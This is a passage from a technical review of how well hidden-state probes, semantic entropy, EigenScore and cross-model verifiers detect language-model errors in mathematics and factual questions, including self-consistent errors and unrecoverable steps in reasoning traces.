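The SVAMP figures are the least certain because the test sets were small. On Llama-3.2-3B's 140 answers, MIND scored 0.80, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.69 to 0.89. The weakest results may also be too favorable. No score is below 0.5, which suggests that the benchmark reversed the ranking of any detector that did worse than chance on the test answers.

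In a timing test with Llama-3.2-3B on four datasets, Azaria and Mitchell's probe took 4.6 seconds for 100 examples and token probability took 4.5 seconds. The model's own judgment took 174 seconds, and comparing five extra samples took 435. These times exclude collecting labels, which takes the most effort when building a probe for a new kind of mathematics.

### Why the transfer fails

The probe may do poorly on mathematics because it reads the hidden state before the model has done the calculation. This fits the results on three-operation equations, where even a specially trained probe found little. It can also explain why predictions made before the answer are weak. But it does not explain why the trivia direction failed on GSM8K, because a direction trained on GSM8K did better at the same token. Nor does it explain why Azizian and colleagues' probes transferred poorly, since they read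 finished answers.

Another explanation is that success depends on different things in different tasks, and each probe learns what matters in its own task. Familiarity seems to matter a great deal for factual questions. When Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues applied the trivia direction to questions about birth years, Mistral 7B's highest-scoring correct answers were about Charles Darwin and Albert Einstein, while its "I don't know" replies scored low. Familiarity is much less useful for a word problem about how many hair clips someone sold in two months, where the difficulty is in the steps.

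Familiarity might also explain why the direction worked on plain arithmetic. A model has seen 5 + 2 many times, almost as it would a common fact, but has rarely if ever seen 531 × 955. One could test this conjecture by comparing only products of equally large numbers. If the direction then failed, it would have been detecting hard questions rather than errors.

The tasks also differ in ways unrelated to correctness. Solutions to word problems are usually longer than answers to trivia questions, and they look different. Azizian and colleagues found that hidden states formed separate clusters for most tasks, while right and wrong answers within a cluster were much closer together. A probe trained on one cluster has no training data from the others. Length may also partly explain the success of the direction trained on GSM8K, since longer problems tend to need more steps and a probe given only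 the question could detect this.

None of these experiments changed the subject from facts to mathematics while keeping length, format and number of steps the same. The city-counting tasks come closest to isolating the number of steps because they keep the same subject, but their statements also get longer. For word problems, the best-supported explanation is that the signal lies in different features, since a usable signal exists and the trivia direction misses it. For equations with several operations that the model reads in one pass, it is more plausible that the model has not finished the calculation.

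### Using a detector on an unfamiliar task

A cautious cutoff can limit how many wrong answers a detector accepts on a task it was not trained on. Azizian and colleagues trained probes on six tasks and tested them on the seventh. They wanted the probes to accept no more than 30% of wrong answers as right. With the default cutoff, the probes accepted 34% on average, but at least 69% in the worst fifth of the tests.

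The researchers then used conformal prediction, a method that sets the cutoff from the scores of known wrong answers. A version designed for several tasks reduced the average to 9%, and four-fifths of the tests stayed at or below 23%, but the probes recognized only 24% of the right answers, down from 52%. A mathematics tool with that rate would send about three-quarters of the correct solutions for another check. A few hundred labeled solutions of the right kind would probably help more than a stricter cutoff.

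## Why errors the model repeats are the hardest to detect

A detector trained on labeled mathematics can catch many errors, but perhaps not the ones a model makes every time. If a model wrongly answers 3,186 each of the fifteen times someone asks for 47 × 68, several kinds of detector will treat the agreement as a sign that the answer is correct. Most research on these self-consistent errors uses factual questions. In that research, hidden-state probes do worse on self-consistent errors than on other errors, though they still do better than other methods.

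### Repeated and varying errors on factual questions

*Too Consistent to Detect* (Tan, Sun and colleagues, 2025) compares how well detectors catch repeated errors and errors that vary between samples. The researchers used SciQ, a set of science exam questions, and TriviaQA, so the results concern facts and not mathematics. Each model first gave its most probable answer. If this was wrong, the researchers sampled 15 more answers. They counted the error as self-consistent only if all 16 answers had the same meaning, according to an automatic test of whether two answers imply each other.

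They then built separate test sets for repeated and varying errors, with the same number of wrong answers and the same number of right answers in each. The table shows AUROC for four types of detector, with two versions of the probe. The averages cover four models with 7 to 14 billion parameters on both sets of questions.

| Detector | Llama 3.1 8B on SciQ, varying errors | Llama 3.1 8B on SciQ, repeated errors | Average, varying errors | Average, repeated errors |
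|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token probability | 0.82 | 0.63 | 0.75 | 0.56 |
| P(True) | 0.76 | 0.63 | 0.79 | 0.66 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.88 | 0.46 | 0.88 | 0.46 |
| Probe trained on the other question set | 0.91 | 0.73 | 0.89 | 0.75 |
| Probe trained on the same question set | 0.92 | 0.79 | 0.91 | 0.81 |

The probe is the best detector of repeated errors, but its score drops by about 0.1 on average. The researchers trained a separate probe on repeated errors, so a lack of suitable training examples can't explain the drop. A developer who trains one probe on a mixture of errors might see a larger drop.

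Tan and colleagues counted errors in nine Qwen and Llama models with 1 to 72 billion parameters. Varying errors became much rarer as the models grew, while the number of repeated errors stayed about the same or rose slightly. Repeated errors therefore made up a larger share of the larger models' errors.

Agreement among a model's answers can also mislead users of commercial models. In *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026), when at least 80% of GPT-4.1's answers to a difficult science question agreed, the shared answer was wrong 48% of the time. These were multiple-choice questions, where wrong answers coincide more easily than in open-ended mathematics.

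### Why disagreement scores fail by construction

Semantic entropy groups sampled answers by meaning and computes the entropy of the groups. If all the answers mean the same thing, they form one group with probability 1, and the entropy is 0, the lowest possible risk score. So ten samples of the wrong answer, 3,186, get the same score as ten samples of the right answer, 3,196.

This also limits the AUROC. Suppose every wrong answer in a test has an entropy of 0, and so does a share u of the right answers. Each wrong answer then ties with that share of the right answers and ranks as less risky than all the others. Since ties count as half,

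AUROC = u / 2

which can't exceed 0.5. The scores that Tan and colleagues measured for semantic entropy on repeated errors lie between 0.36 and 0.54. The few above 0.5 are possible because common versions of the method also use the probabilities of the sampled answers, which differ even when the meaning is the same.

Using hidden states does not solve this problem if the detector still measures disagreement. EigenScore, one of the detectors in the *OpenHalDet* comparison, is an example. As Srey, Wu and colleagues (2026) explain in *Learning Uncertainty from Sequential Internal Dispersion in Large Language Models*, it measures how consistent the hidden states of several sampled answers are. For K answers, the score is

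EigenScore = (1/K) × log det(Σ + αI) = (1/K) × (log λ₁ + log λ₂ + … + log λ_K)

Here Σ is the K × K matrix of covariances between the hidden states of each pair of answers, I is the identity matrix, and α is a small constant, such as 0.001, that keeps the formula from taking the logarithm of zero. The λs are the eigenvalues of Σ + αI, which measure how far the answers spread out in independent directions. A higher score means more spread and therefore more risk.

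Suppose there are ten answers, and the numbers in each hidden state have a variance of 1. If the hidden states are unrelated, all ten eigenvalues are close to 1 and the score is about 0. If they are identical, every entry in Σ is 1, so Σ has one eigenvalue of 10 and nine of 0. With α added, the score is

(log 10.001 + 9 × log 0.001) / 10 ≈ −6.0

This is the lowest possible score with these variances, whether the repeated answer is right or wrong. In practice, differences in wording raise the score a little, but they have no particular connection to correctness.

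*Rethinking Hallucinations* (2026) tested several common scores, including perplexity (based on token probabilities), and likewise found that they track a model's consistency more than its correctness. A trained probe does not have this limit because it is trained on labels for correctness rather than agreement, so its worse performance on repeated errors needs another explanation.

### Recall instead of truth

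The probe may have learned to recognize something that usually accompanies right answers. Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025) argue in *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* that for factual questions, the probe recognizes recall. Language models strongly associate Barack Obama with Chicago. The association helps a model name a city where Obama studied, but it can also lead the model to give Chicago as his birthplace, which the researchers call an associated hallucination. If a model has learned nothing about Brenda Johnston and guesses that she was born in Portland, they call the mistake an unassociated hallucination.

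To tell the two kinds of error apart, they had models complete 12,293 factual prompts and then blocked attention to the name in each prompt. They classified an error as associated if this changed the model's output probabilities more than it did for the average right answer. LLaMA-3-8B gave 3,506 right answers, 1,406 associated hallucinations and 7,381 unassociated ones. The table shows how well five detectors separated each kind of error from right answers, measured by AUROC.

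| Detector | Unassociated | Associated |
|---|---|---|
| Probe on the last token | 0.93 | 0.69 |
| Probe on the name | 0.91 | 0.65 |
| Probe on attention to the name | 0.92 | 0.58 |
| Token probability | 0.86 | 0.49 |
| Wikipedia page views of the subject | 0.87 | 0.48 |

The method in the last row needs no access to the model, yet it performs almost as well as the probes on unassociated hallucinations. Much of a probe's success on factual questions may therefore come from detecting unfamiliar subjects. Familiarity does not help detect associated hallucinations, which mostly concern well-known subjects. These hallucinations made up 14% of the answers about the most popular subjects but 1% of those about the least popular.

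Cheang and colleagues had a similar problem when they trained the model to decline questions it would get wrong. After training on 1,000 unassociated hallucinations, it declined 82% of new unassociated cases, but after training on 1,000 associated ones, it declined only 33% of new associated cases.

This is partly due to how the researchers sorted the errors. They classified errors as associated when the model relied on the name as much as it does for right answers, so the hidden states for both were likely to look similar. They reduced this concern by also altering the hidden states of the name and the last token, which again affected right answers and associated errors in similar ways. The last-token probe still scored 0.69, so the hidden states contain some information that separates these errors from right answers.

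The model probably often repeats associated hallucinations across samples, since it concentrates its probability on a few answers and detectors based on consistency also had trouble with these errors. However, the study does not report how many recurred in every sample.

Something similar may happen in mathematics, but this is an inference, because the study covers only facts and a model does not recall 47 × 68 the way it recalls a birthplace. In the earlier carry example, several partial rules could all support the wrong first digit of 147 + 255, and the model would then produce it with the same strong support as a right digit. A probe that had learned to recognize strong support would rate the wrong digit as safe.

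### Confident errors on questions the model can answer

Models also make confident errors on questions they can answer correctly. In *HACK*, Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues (2025) asked three models (7 to 9 billion parameters) each factual question six times and kept the questions a model always got right. They then changed the text before the question. Llama-3.1-8B had named the polar bear as Greenland's national animal, but switched to the Arctic fox after an instruction to be truthful and accurate. Such changes led to errors on 3% to 14% of the questions, depending on the model, the questions and the type of prompt.

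Between 9% and 43% of these errors had high certainty. The researchers measured certainty by the probability of the answer's first token, by its lead over the next most probable token, and by semantic entropy. For each measure, they set the cutoff where it best separated right answers from wrong ones.

Models trained to follow instructions were more confident in such errors. *Trust Me, I'm Wrong* (Simhi, Itzhak and colleagues, 2025) found that about 20% of the base Mistral model's errors had a first-token probability of at least 0.5. In the instruction-trained version, about 20% had a probability of at least 0.9.

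Probes did relatively well on high-certainty errors. In *HACK*, methods that withhold an answer when the model is uncertain caught far fewer of these errors than of errors in general, while a linear probe did only slightly worse on them. A probe trained with extra high-certainty errors did best, beating the existing methods by 1% to 5%.

This is a smaller loss than Tan and colleagues found, possibly because the models in *HACK* could produce the right answer and their hidden states may have contained traces of it. A model that gives the same wrong answer 16 times to an unchanged question may never compute the right one, so its hidden states would contain no trace of it. In arithmetic, the models that accepted "5 + 8 = 16" could work out 13, but a model that always computes 47 × 8 as 366 might never produce 376 internally.

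### Unanimous answers to financial questions

In the test closest to mathematics, Wang (2026, *Confidently Wrong*) gave three models excerpts from financial filings, each with a question that required them to find one to three numbers and calculate a change, ratio or share. The models wrote out their steps. The main set, FinQA, had about 6,100 questions. Wang sampled eight more answers to many of these questions, including all those a model got wrong, and called an answer confident if all eight agreed with it to within 2%.

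The probe was a logistic regression on hidden states from two-thirds of the way through the model, averaged over all response tokens. Wang compared it with P(True) and three measures of token probability. The table gives the AUROC on FinQA for the probe and the best of these output-based measures.

| | Qwen3-8B | Llama-3.1-8B | Gemma-2-9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of answers that were unanimous | 82% | 36% | 72% |
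| Share of unanimous answers that were wrong | 23% | 15% | 20% |
| Probe, unanimous answers | 0.77 | 0.70 | 0.76 |
| Best output-based measure, unanimous answers | 0.62 | 0.55 | 0.62 |
| Probe, other answers | 0.72 | 0.73 | 0.72 |
| Best output-based measure, other answers | 0.67 | 0.68 | 0.65 |

The output-based measures are weak on unanimous answers, but the probe still works. For two of the models, it scores higher on unanimous answers than on other answers. The paper's summary gives slightly wider ranges (0.68 to 0.77 for the probe and 0.55 to 0.63 for the best alternative) because it includes a second question set, TAT-QA. The models gave only 44 to 74 unanimous wrong answers in that set, and for two of the three models the probe's lead there could be due to chance.

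The design of the two studies may explain why repeated errors reduced probe performance less in Wang's study than in Tan and colleagues'. Wang compared unanimous wrong answers with unanimous right ones, and uncertain wrong answers with uncertain right ones, so a probe that only recognized uncertainty would do badly in both groups. Tan and colleagues apparently did not match the right answers in this way. Their probe could therefore identify many varying errors just by recognizing uncertainty, but this would not help with repeated errors. Some of the drop from 0.92 to 0.79 may come from losing that signal.

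The FinQA probe may still be detecting difficult questions more than wrong calculations. A probe that read the hidden state before the model had written anything scored 0.70 to 0.73 on unanimous answers. Reading the response raised the score by 0.04 for Qwen3-8B and Gemma-2-9B and hardly changed it for Llama-3.1-8B. Wang also trained a probe on a copy of Qwen3-8B with random weights, which scored 0.625 on a smaller sample of all answers. Because this probe used only surface features of the text, its score is a fairer baseline than 0.5.

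Bulut controls for problem difficulty by comparing right and wrong answers to the same problem. This is impossible for self-consistent errors, because every sample gives the same wrong answer and there is no right answer to compare it with. Any AUROC for these errors therefore compares wrong answers to some problems with right answers to others.

The types of error give some reason to expect similar results in mathematics. In 38% to 53% of the unanimous wrong answers, the model had all the right numbers in its working but reached the wrong result, for instance by applying the wrong operation. The probe scored 0.70 to 0.74 on these, while a classifier combining the output-based measures scored 0.50 to 0.56. Another 11% to 12% had the wrong sign, and the probe scored 0.74 to 0.81 on those.

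A reviewer could use such a probe to decide what to check first. Checking the 20% of all answers that the probe rated riskiest would find 40% of Qwen3-8B's unanimous errors, compared with 25% using the combined output-based measures. The figures were 26% and 11% for Llama-3.1-8B, and 33% and 22% for Gemma-2-9B. The reviewer would still miss most of the unanimous errors. The probe also needed training on each set of questions, since moving it between FinQA and TAT-QA lowered its AUROC by 0.07 to 0.16.

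### What an overall score can hide

As mentioned earlier, an overall AUROC can hide poor results on confident errors. If 30% of a model's errors are confident and the detector scores 0.60 on them and 0.90 on the rest, the overall score is

0.3 × 0.60 + 0.7 × 0.90 = 0.81

If the scores follow bell curves of equal width and the operator accepts false alarms on 10% of correct answers, the detector catches only 18% of confident errors, compared with about 70% of other errors.

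Out of 100 errors, the detector would catch 49 of the 70 less confident ones and 5 of the 30 confident ones, leaving 46 errors, 25 of them confident. The number of errors would fall by more than half, but the share that are confident would rise from 30% to 54%. If users saw only the answers that passed the check, most of the errors they saw would look certain.

The overall score can also fall without any change in how well the detector detects each kind of error. If a larger model makes fewer uncertain errors, so that 60% of its errors are confident, the same detector scores 0.6 × 0.60 + 0.4 × 0.90 = 0.72. Reporting a separate score for each kind of error would avoid this confusion.

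### Using a second model

Different models often make different repeated errors. Tan and colleagues found that Llama3.1-70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions on which Qwen2.5-14B made self-consistent errors. The Llama model is five times larger, which may account for some of the difference. But Simhi and colleagues also found little overlap between the errors that models of similar size made on questions both could answer.

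Tan and colleagues used this to build a cross-model probe. They give the question and the first model's answer to a second model, the verifier, and record the verifier's hidden states as it reads them. One probe is trained on the first model's hidden states and another on the verifier's. The final risk score is a weighted average:

score = (1 − λ) × s_M + λ × s_V

where s_M and s_V are the scores from the first model and the verifier. The researchers choose the weight λ, between 0 and 1, that works best on separate validation data. The verifier only has to read the answer once, so this costs much less than drawing more samples.

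For Llama 3.1 8B on SciQ, the verifier raised the AUROC on repeated errors from 0.79 to 0.87. Across all four models and both question sets, the average rose from 0.81 to 0.86. When the researchers trained the probes on one question set and tested them on the other, the average rose from 0.75 to 0.83. The cross-model probe still did worse on repeated errors than on varying ones.

The next table shows how well each verifier detected Qwen2.5-7B's repeated errors on SciQ. The probe on the model's own hidden states scored 0.83.

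| Verifier | AUROC, verifier alone | AUROC, combined | Weight on the verifier (λ) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.81 | 0.84 | 0.25 |
| Llama3.2-3B | 0.81 | 0.85 | 0.50 |
| Llama3.1-70B | 0.87 | 0.88 | 0.85 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 0.87 | 0.87 | 1.00 |

Even a 3-billion-parameter verifier helped a little, although on its own it was worse than the original probe. With the 70-billion-parameter verifier, nearly all the weight went to the verifier, and with the 72-billion-parameter one, the first model's hidden states were not used. The large gains therefore come mainly from having a stronger model read the answer. This is useful in practice, but it does not help with errors by the strongest available model, because there is no stronger model to check them.

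A second model might be good at catching repeated errors in mathematics, where models seem to share few wrong answers. In *LLMs as a Jury* (2026), four models from different families never all agreed on a wrong answer in 530 mathematics problems. On 198 difficult science questions, all four agreed on an answer that was marked wrong six times, but two of those answers were right and had been marked wrong because of their format. The test compared written answers, so it does not show how well a cross-model probe would work.

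In *Masked by Consensus*, Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026) trained probes on factual and mathematical questions to predict from the question alone whether a model would answer correctly. The probes used either that model's hidden states or another model's. On factual questions where one model was right and the other wrong, the model's own hidden states had an advantage of about 5%, but they had no advantage on mathematics.

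This fits the view that factual probes partly measure whether the model recalls the fact, while mathematical probes that see only the question mostly measure how hard the question is. Two models of similar size may well contain the same information about difficulty. Any advantage from a cross-model probe in mathematics would then have to come from how the verifier processes the answer, for example if it computes 376 when it reads "47 × 8 =".

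### Repeated errors in mathematics

Self-consistent errors do occur in mathematics, and reasoning can make wrong answers more alike. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, sampled eight answers per problem from Qwen3 models with their reasoning mode on and off. Because the weights are the same in both modes, differences in training can't explain the results. For each problem, Althoubi calculated the chance that two randomly chosen wrong answers are the same:

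C = the sum over all wrong answers a of n_a × (n_a − 1) / (n × (n − 1))

where n is the number of wrong samples and n_a is how many of them gave the answer a. If six samples are wrong, four with 3,186 and two with 3,206, then C = (4 × 3 + 2 × 1) / (6 × 5) = 0.47.

| Test | Model | Reasoning off | Reasoning on |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | Qwen3-8B | 0.38 | 0.51 |
| MATH-500 | Qwen3-32B | 0.30 | 0.49 |
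| AIME | Qwen3-8B | 0.14 | 0.26 |
| AIME | Qwen3-32B | 0.10 | 0.19 |

The increase remained when Althoubi compared only problems on which both modes gave at least two wrong answers. But reasoning also made errors much rarer. With reasoning off, the 8-billion-parameter model gave at least two wrong answers on 117 of the 500 MATH problems, compared with 25 with reasoning on. The total number of repeated errors may therefore have fallen even though the remaining errors were more alike. For the same model, a high probability for the answer was a sign that it was right with reasoning off, but that it was wrong with reasoning on.

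Unanimous answers are least reliable on hard problems. *Verification Beats Voting, If the Verifier Is Stronger* (2026) describes a system that checks a model's answers only when they disagree. On GSM8K, it skipped the check for 74.1% of the problems. On JEEBench, a set of Indian engineering entrance exam problems in mathematics, physics and chemistry, it skipped the check for only 10.1%. Of those unchecked answers, 46.2% were wrong.

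None of these studies examined hidden states. No published test on GSM8K or MATH appears to score probes separately on repeated and varying errors. On MATH with Llama-3.1-8B, Srey and colleagues measured an AUROC of 0.74 for semantic entropy, a sampling method, and 0.80 for Azaria and Mitchell's probe. They suggest that self-consistent errors may be one reason sampling methods give unstable results, but they did not separate those errors from others.

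Two other studies compare probes with a model's confidence. Yuan and colleagues' probe flagged many errors for which the model reported high confidence, but the model might have given different answers if asked again. *The Knowing-Saying Gap* (2026) uses 1,400 solutions to multi-step problems, with errors that a program inserted by fixed rules. The model did not make these errors, so the test can't show whether probes detect the errors it would repeat.

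A direct test would sample many solutions to each problem and compare unanimous wrong answers with unanimous right ones. To check whether the probe detects more than difficulty, researchers could compare it with a probe that reads only the question. They would need many problems, because a model that solves most of MATH makes few unanimous errors.

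## What detectors miss in long reasoning traces

A reasoning model can write thousands of tokens before it answers. If a detector shows only that such a trace is probably wrong, the user still has to decide whether to rerun the model, go back to an earlier step or give up. The right choice depends on how the attempt failed. *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures* (October 2026) tested whether hidden states reveal this in two Qwen3 reasoning models, with 4 and 8 billion parameters.

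The researchers used 35,854 problems. Most came from the hardest part of DeepMath-103K, a large collection of difficult mathematics problems, and the rest from MATH. Each model attempted nearly every problem four times, which gave 144,000 traces per model. The smaller model reached a wrong answer in 20% of its traces and the larger one in 17%.

### Three ways a trace can fail

The researchers cut each trace into steps of at least 400 tokens. At selected steps, they had the model continue several times from that point and counted how many of these rollouts reached the right answer. The share of successes estimates the value of the point:

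V(t) = P(right answer | the problem and steps 1 to t)

Step 0 is the problem on its own. A low value need not be final, because the model may still notice its mistake. The researchers therefore also compute the best reachable value, which is the highest value at the current step or any later step of the same trace:

V*(t) = max(V(t), V(t + 1), …, V(T))

where T is the last step. This number can only fall or stay the same as the trace goes on. The unrecoverable step, which the paper calls the PIT step, is the first one at which V*(t) is 0.1 or less.

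If V* is already 0.1 or lower at step 0, the wrong trace is a capability gap, meaning that the model hardly ever solves the problem from any point. If V* starts above 0.1 and drops to it partway through, the trace is a lost trace. If V* stays above 0.1 to the end, the trace is a near miss, meaning that another attempt from the same point could well have given the right answer.

An invented example uses a ten-step trace with eight rollouts at each sampled step. As in the study, the sampled steps are 0, 1, 2 and every second step after that.

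| Step | 0 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 6 | 8 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Successful rollouts out of 8 | 4 | 5 | 0 | 3 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| V(t) | 0.50 | 0.63 | 0 | 0.38 | 0.25 | 0 | 0 |
| V*(t) | 0.63 | 0.63 | 0.38 | 0.38 | 0.25 | 0 | 0 |

All eight rollouts from step 2 fail, but three from step 4 succeed, so the trace was still recoverable at step 2. The unrecoverable step is step 8, though the damage may have happened in step 7, which got no rollouts. If two rollouts from step 10 had succeeded, the trace would have been a near miss.

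An older definition uses the first step with the lowest value, here step 2. The two definitions gave the same step in only 15% of real lost traces for the smaller model and 13% for the larger one.

Some points got 16 rollouts. One lucky success in 16 does not make a point recoverable, because 1/16 is slightly below the threshold of 0.1. With eight rollouts or fewer, one success is enough.

The term "capability gap" is too strong for what the test shows, because each rollout stopped after 4,096 tokens, while the original traces could run to 16,000. Some problems that seem to be beyond the model may just need a longer solution.

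### What the probe adds to the text

The main probe is a transformer with about 16 million parameters. It reads the hidden states of layers 23 and 24 at one token per step and predicts whether the final answer will be right. On new problems, it reached an AUROC of 0.81 for both models. Its calibration errors were low, at 0.014 and 0.024.

For comparison, the researchers trained a classifier without access to the hidden states, using only eleven features of the written trace, such as how often the model checked its work or backtracked, where the final answer appeared, and the number of sentences. These features don't capture the mathematical content, yet the classifier scored 0.78 for the smaller model and 0.77 for the larger one, almost nine-tenths of the probe's advantage over guessing.

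The researchers had decided in advance to credit the hidden states only if a probe beat the best such baseline by at least 0.05. The main probe's lead was about 0.035, too large to be chance but below that margin. Adding the probe's score to the text features raised the classifier's AUROC by about 0.04, so the hidden states contain information that these features miss.

Much of the probe's signal also overlaps with simple properties of the task. When the researchers controlled for trace length, problem difficulty, problem source, answer length and whether the answer was a number, the AUROC fell to 0.73 and 0.72. Such controls matter because a probe that seems to detect a kind of reasoning can be detecting only a format, as *Linear Probes Detect Task Format, Not Reasoning Mode* showed.

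### Lost traces look more correct than near misses

The next table shows how common each type of failure was and how often the probe missed it. A miss is a wrong trace that the probe gave at least a 50% chance of being right.

| Type of failure | Share of wrong traces, 4B | Share of wrong traces, 8B | Missed, 4B | Missed, 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gap | 56% | 53% | 72% | 80% |
| Lost trace | 39% | 38% | 71% | 81% |
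| Near miss | 5% | 9% | 49% | 47% |

Overall, the probe missed about 78% of the larger model's wrong traces. The cutoff explains a good part of this. The model was right 83% of the time, so a calibrated probe gives most traces better than even odds of being correct. A trace with a score of 0.6 passes, although four in ten such traces are wrong. An operator could catch more errors by raising the cutoff, but this would also produce more false alarms.

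The probe missed 81% of lost traces but only 47% of near misses, and the cutoff does not explain the difference. Some of the difference comes from the problems and the traces themselves. After the researchers adjusted for the model's initial chance of success, trace length, difficulty and the position of the answer, the gap was 12.5 percentage points for the larger model and 3.7 points for the smaller one. The smaller model's gap was below the 8 points they had set in advance as the smallest effect worth counting.

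A plausible reason is that the model's answer is less settled in near misses. Even at the end of a near miss, the model would still reach the right answer in more than one of ten new continuations, and its hidden states may reflect this. In a lost trace, the model has stopped producing the right answer, much as it does with self-consistent errors, which detectors also find difficult. The comparison is only partial because the researchers counted the right answers among the continuations but did not report whether the wrong ones agreed with each other.

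The hidden states do contain information that separates lost traces from near misses. The researchers trained another probe on the same layers, using rollout success rates as the targets for wrong traces. They then tested both probes on pairs of one lost trace and one near miss. For the larger model, the original probe rated the lost trace as more likely to be right in 76% of the pairs, and the new probe did so in 40%. For the smaller model, the figures were 67% and 36%.

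The reversal probably comes from the new targets, since a near miss by definition ends with a success rate above 0.1 and a lost trace does not. The two probes also differed in their attention pattern and training schedule, so the experiment does not prove this. The new ordering came with a small drop, about 0.025, in the probe's AUROC for telling right traces from wrong ones.

The main probe misses capability gaps and lost traces equally often, so neither its score nor its cutoff helps a user tell them apart. The distinction matters because retrying a problem the model cannot solve wastes time. To distinguish the two, the researchers trained a classifier on the output of transcoders, which are trained to approximate a model's feed-forward blocks using a very large number of mostly inactive features. The classifier reached an AUROC of 0.72 for the larger model and 0.67 for the smaller one,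 compared with 0.67 and 0.62 for the best classifier without access to the activations.

The same classifier scored lower, at 0.65 and 0.58, when it read the hidden states directly. A developer would have done better using the problem text, the trace lengths and similar outside information. Some of the supposed failures were correct answers that the grading program had marked wrong or could not verify. When the researchers removed the doubtful cases, the transcoder classifier's lead grew from about 0.05 to 0.083 for the larger model and 0.065 for the smaller one.

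### Finding the unrecoverable step

If a detector could find the unrecoverable step, the model could return to the point just before it instead of starting again. The step usually comes late. In half of the lost traces, it lay beyond 70% of the trace for the smaller model and beyond 75% for the larger one. This suggests a very simple competitor, the length rule:

t = round(f × (L − 1))

where L is the number of steps and f is a constant fitted on other problems. With f = 0.75 and 21 steps, the rule always picks step 15. A prediction counts as a hit if it is within two steps of the unrecoverable step, so this one would succeed for any true position from 13 to 17.

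The researchers then trained a probe specifically to find the unrecoverable step. It reads a finished trace and gives each step a probability of being that step. They trained it on 8,971 lost traces by the smaller model, using two training variants with five runs each. A different probe estimates the rollout success rate at each step and finds the unrecoverable step by applying the definition above to those estimates. The table gives the share of hits.

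| Method | Model | Lost traces tested | Hits | Hits by the length rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe trained to find the step | 4B | 2,289 | 46.3% | 46.9% |
| The same, tested on separately made labels | 4B | 818 | 42.9% | 44.6% |
| Average of five such probes | 4B | 2,289 | 49.5% | 46.9% |
| Probe that estimates success rates | 4B | 205 to 242 | 36.4% | 48.1% |
| Probe that estimates success rates | 8B | 2,805 to 2,918 | 42.9% | 50.3% |

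The probe trained for the task did not beat the length rule in any of the ten runs. Averaging five probes gave a lead of 2.6 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.2 to 5.0. For the other training variant, the lead was 1.7 points and could be due to chance. The 2.6-point lead suggests that the hidden states contain a little more information than the length of the trace. In about a third of the lost traces, only one of the two methods found the step, and each succeeded about equally often, which also suggests this.

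The probe that estimates success rates did worse than the rule in every run. Its estimates were poor. For the larger model, they were off by 0.126 on average, more than the 0.109 that would result from always answering 0.

The researchers looked for a sudden drop in the main probe's score, which a monitor might watch for instead, and found very little. For the larger model, the predicted chance of success was 3.5 percentage points lower at the unrecoverable step than at other steps, but only 0.5 points lower than at steps in a similar position. For the smaller model, the difference from steps in a similar position was not detectable.

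Detectors that run while the model is still writing have a further limitation, because whether a step is unrecoverable depends on what comes next. In the invented trace, all eight rollouts from step 2 fail, but the model is back on course at step 4. A detector that stopped at step 2 would have missed that recovery. *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures* proves that no function of the text so far can exactly compute V* when later steps could still change it. The proof does not establish how large the error must be. It also does not apply to the probe trained to find the step, which failed even with access to the whole trace.

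The researchers simulated a search that uses rollouts to find the step, repeatedly halving the interval in which it must lie. The search came within two steps of the labeled one in 80.4% of 818 lost traces and checked an average of 6.6 points per trace. The 80.4% figure is not comparable with the hits in the table, because the search used the same stored rollouts that defined the labels. Fresh rollouts would agree with the labels less often. The method also takes a lot of compute, roughly 26 to 53 extra continuations per trace at four to eight rollouts per point.

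### Noisy labels and misplaced readings

The labels are uncertain because they rest on so few rollouts. If the model would still succeed 20% of the time from some point, eight independent rollouts from there would all fail with a probability of 0.8⁸, or 17%, and four would all fail with a probability of 41%. Labels based on 16 rollouts agreed with a more thorough reference about 75% of the time, and labels based on 8 agreed with it about 64% of the time. When the researchers relabeled 815 lost traces using a different number of rollouts, 84 received a different failure type.

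Even a perfect detector would therefore score well below 100%, though nobody knows by how much. The researchers consider this the main reason for the weak results. It would also explain why averaging several probes helped.

A bug in the program that saved the hidden states adds to the doubt, because it read them up to 512 tokens too early. For about half of the traces, the state saved for the last step came from an earlier step, and the researchers did not rerun the experiments with corrected positions. Orgad and colleagues found that the error signal can be much stronger at the answer tokens than elsewhere, so the bug could have made the probes much less accurate. It may also have distorted the comparison with the text classifier, which had the complete trace, including the answer.

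In these experiments, the probes could not find the unrecoverable step in the stored activations. A better probe might find it. Both models belong to one family, so the result may not hold for others.

### A wrong step may not be the unrecoverable one

Several other studies report success in detecting errors at individual steps, but most look for false steps rather than unrecoverable ones. When a model writes "37 + 48 = 75", the step is immediately false, but the trace is still recoverable if the model would often recheck the sum later. It becomes unrecoverable only when the model settles on 75. *ReasoningFlow* found that most wrong steps never affect the final answer. A step might also ruin a solution without containing a false statement, for instance by choosing a valid method that doesn't solve the problem.

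Alvarez and Baheri look for the first wrong step. They assume that hidden states move smoothly from step to step during correct reasoning and jump at the first error. To measure the jump, they built a detector that they call the teacher. It shifts and scales the hidden state h of each step using the correct steps of the same trace:

h̃ = (h − average of the correct steps) / (spread of the correct steps + a small constant)

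The teacher then scores each step by its position, speed and change of direction. Nobody could use it in practice, since it needs labels showing which steps are correct. Alvarez and Baheri present it as an upper bound on what the hidden states reveal, but part of the answer comes from the formula itself. If only one step comes before the error, that step is the average, so its distance from the average is 0 whatever it contains.

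They also trained a student, a network that imitates the teacher but reads only the hidden states. The table compares the teacher and student with two simpler methods on ProcessBench and PRM800K, two sets of mathematical solutions with labeled steps. The AUROC columns cover all steps, and the others show how often each method identified the first wrong step.

| Method | ProcessBench, AUROC | ProcessBench, first error | PRM800K, AUROC | PRM800K, first error |
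|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher (needs the labels) | 0.91 | 68.7% | 0.99 | 88.4% |
| Student | 0.75 | 34.4% | 1.00 | 92.9% |
| Linear probe | 0.68 | 24.4% | 0.91 | 68.8% |
| Entropy of the next token | 0.57 | 46.3% | 0.55 | 43.8% |

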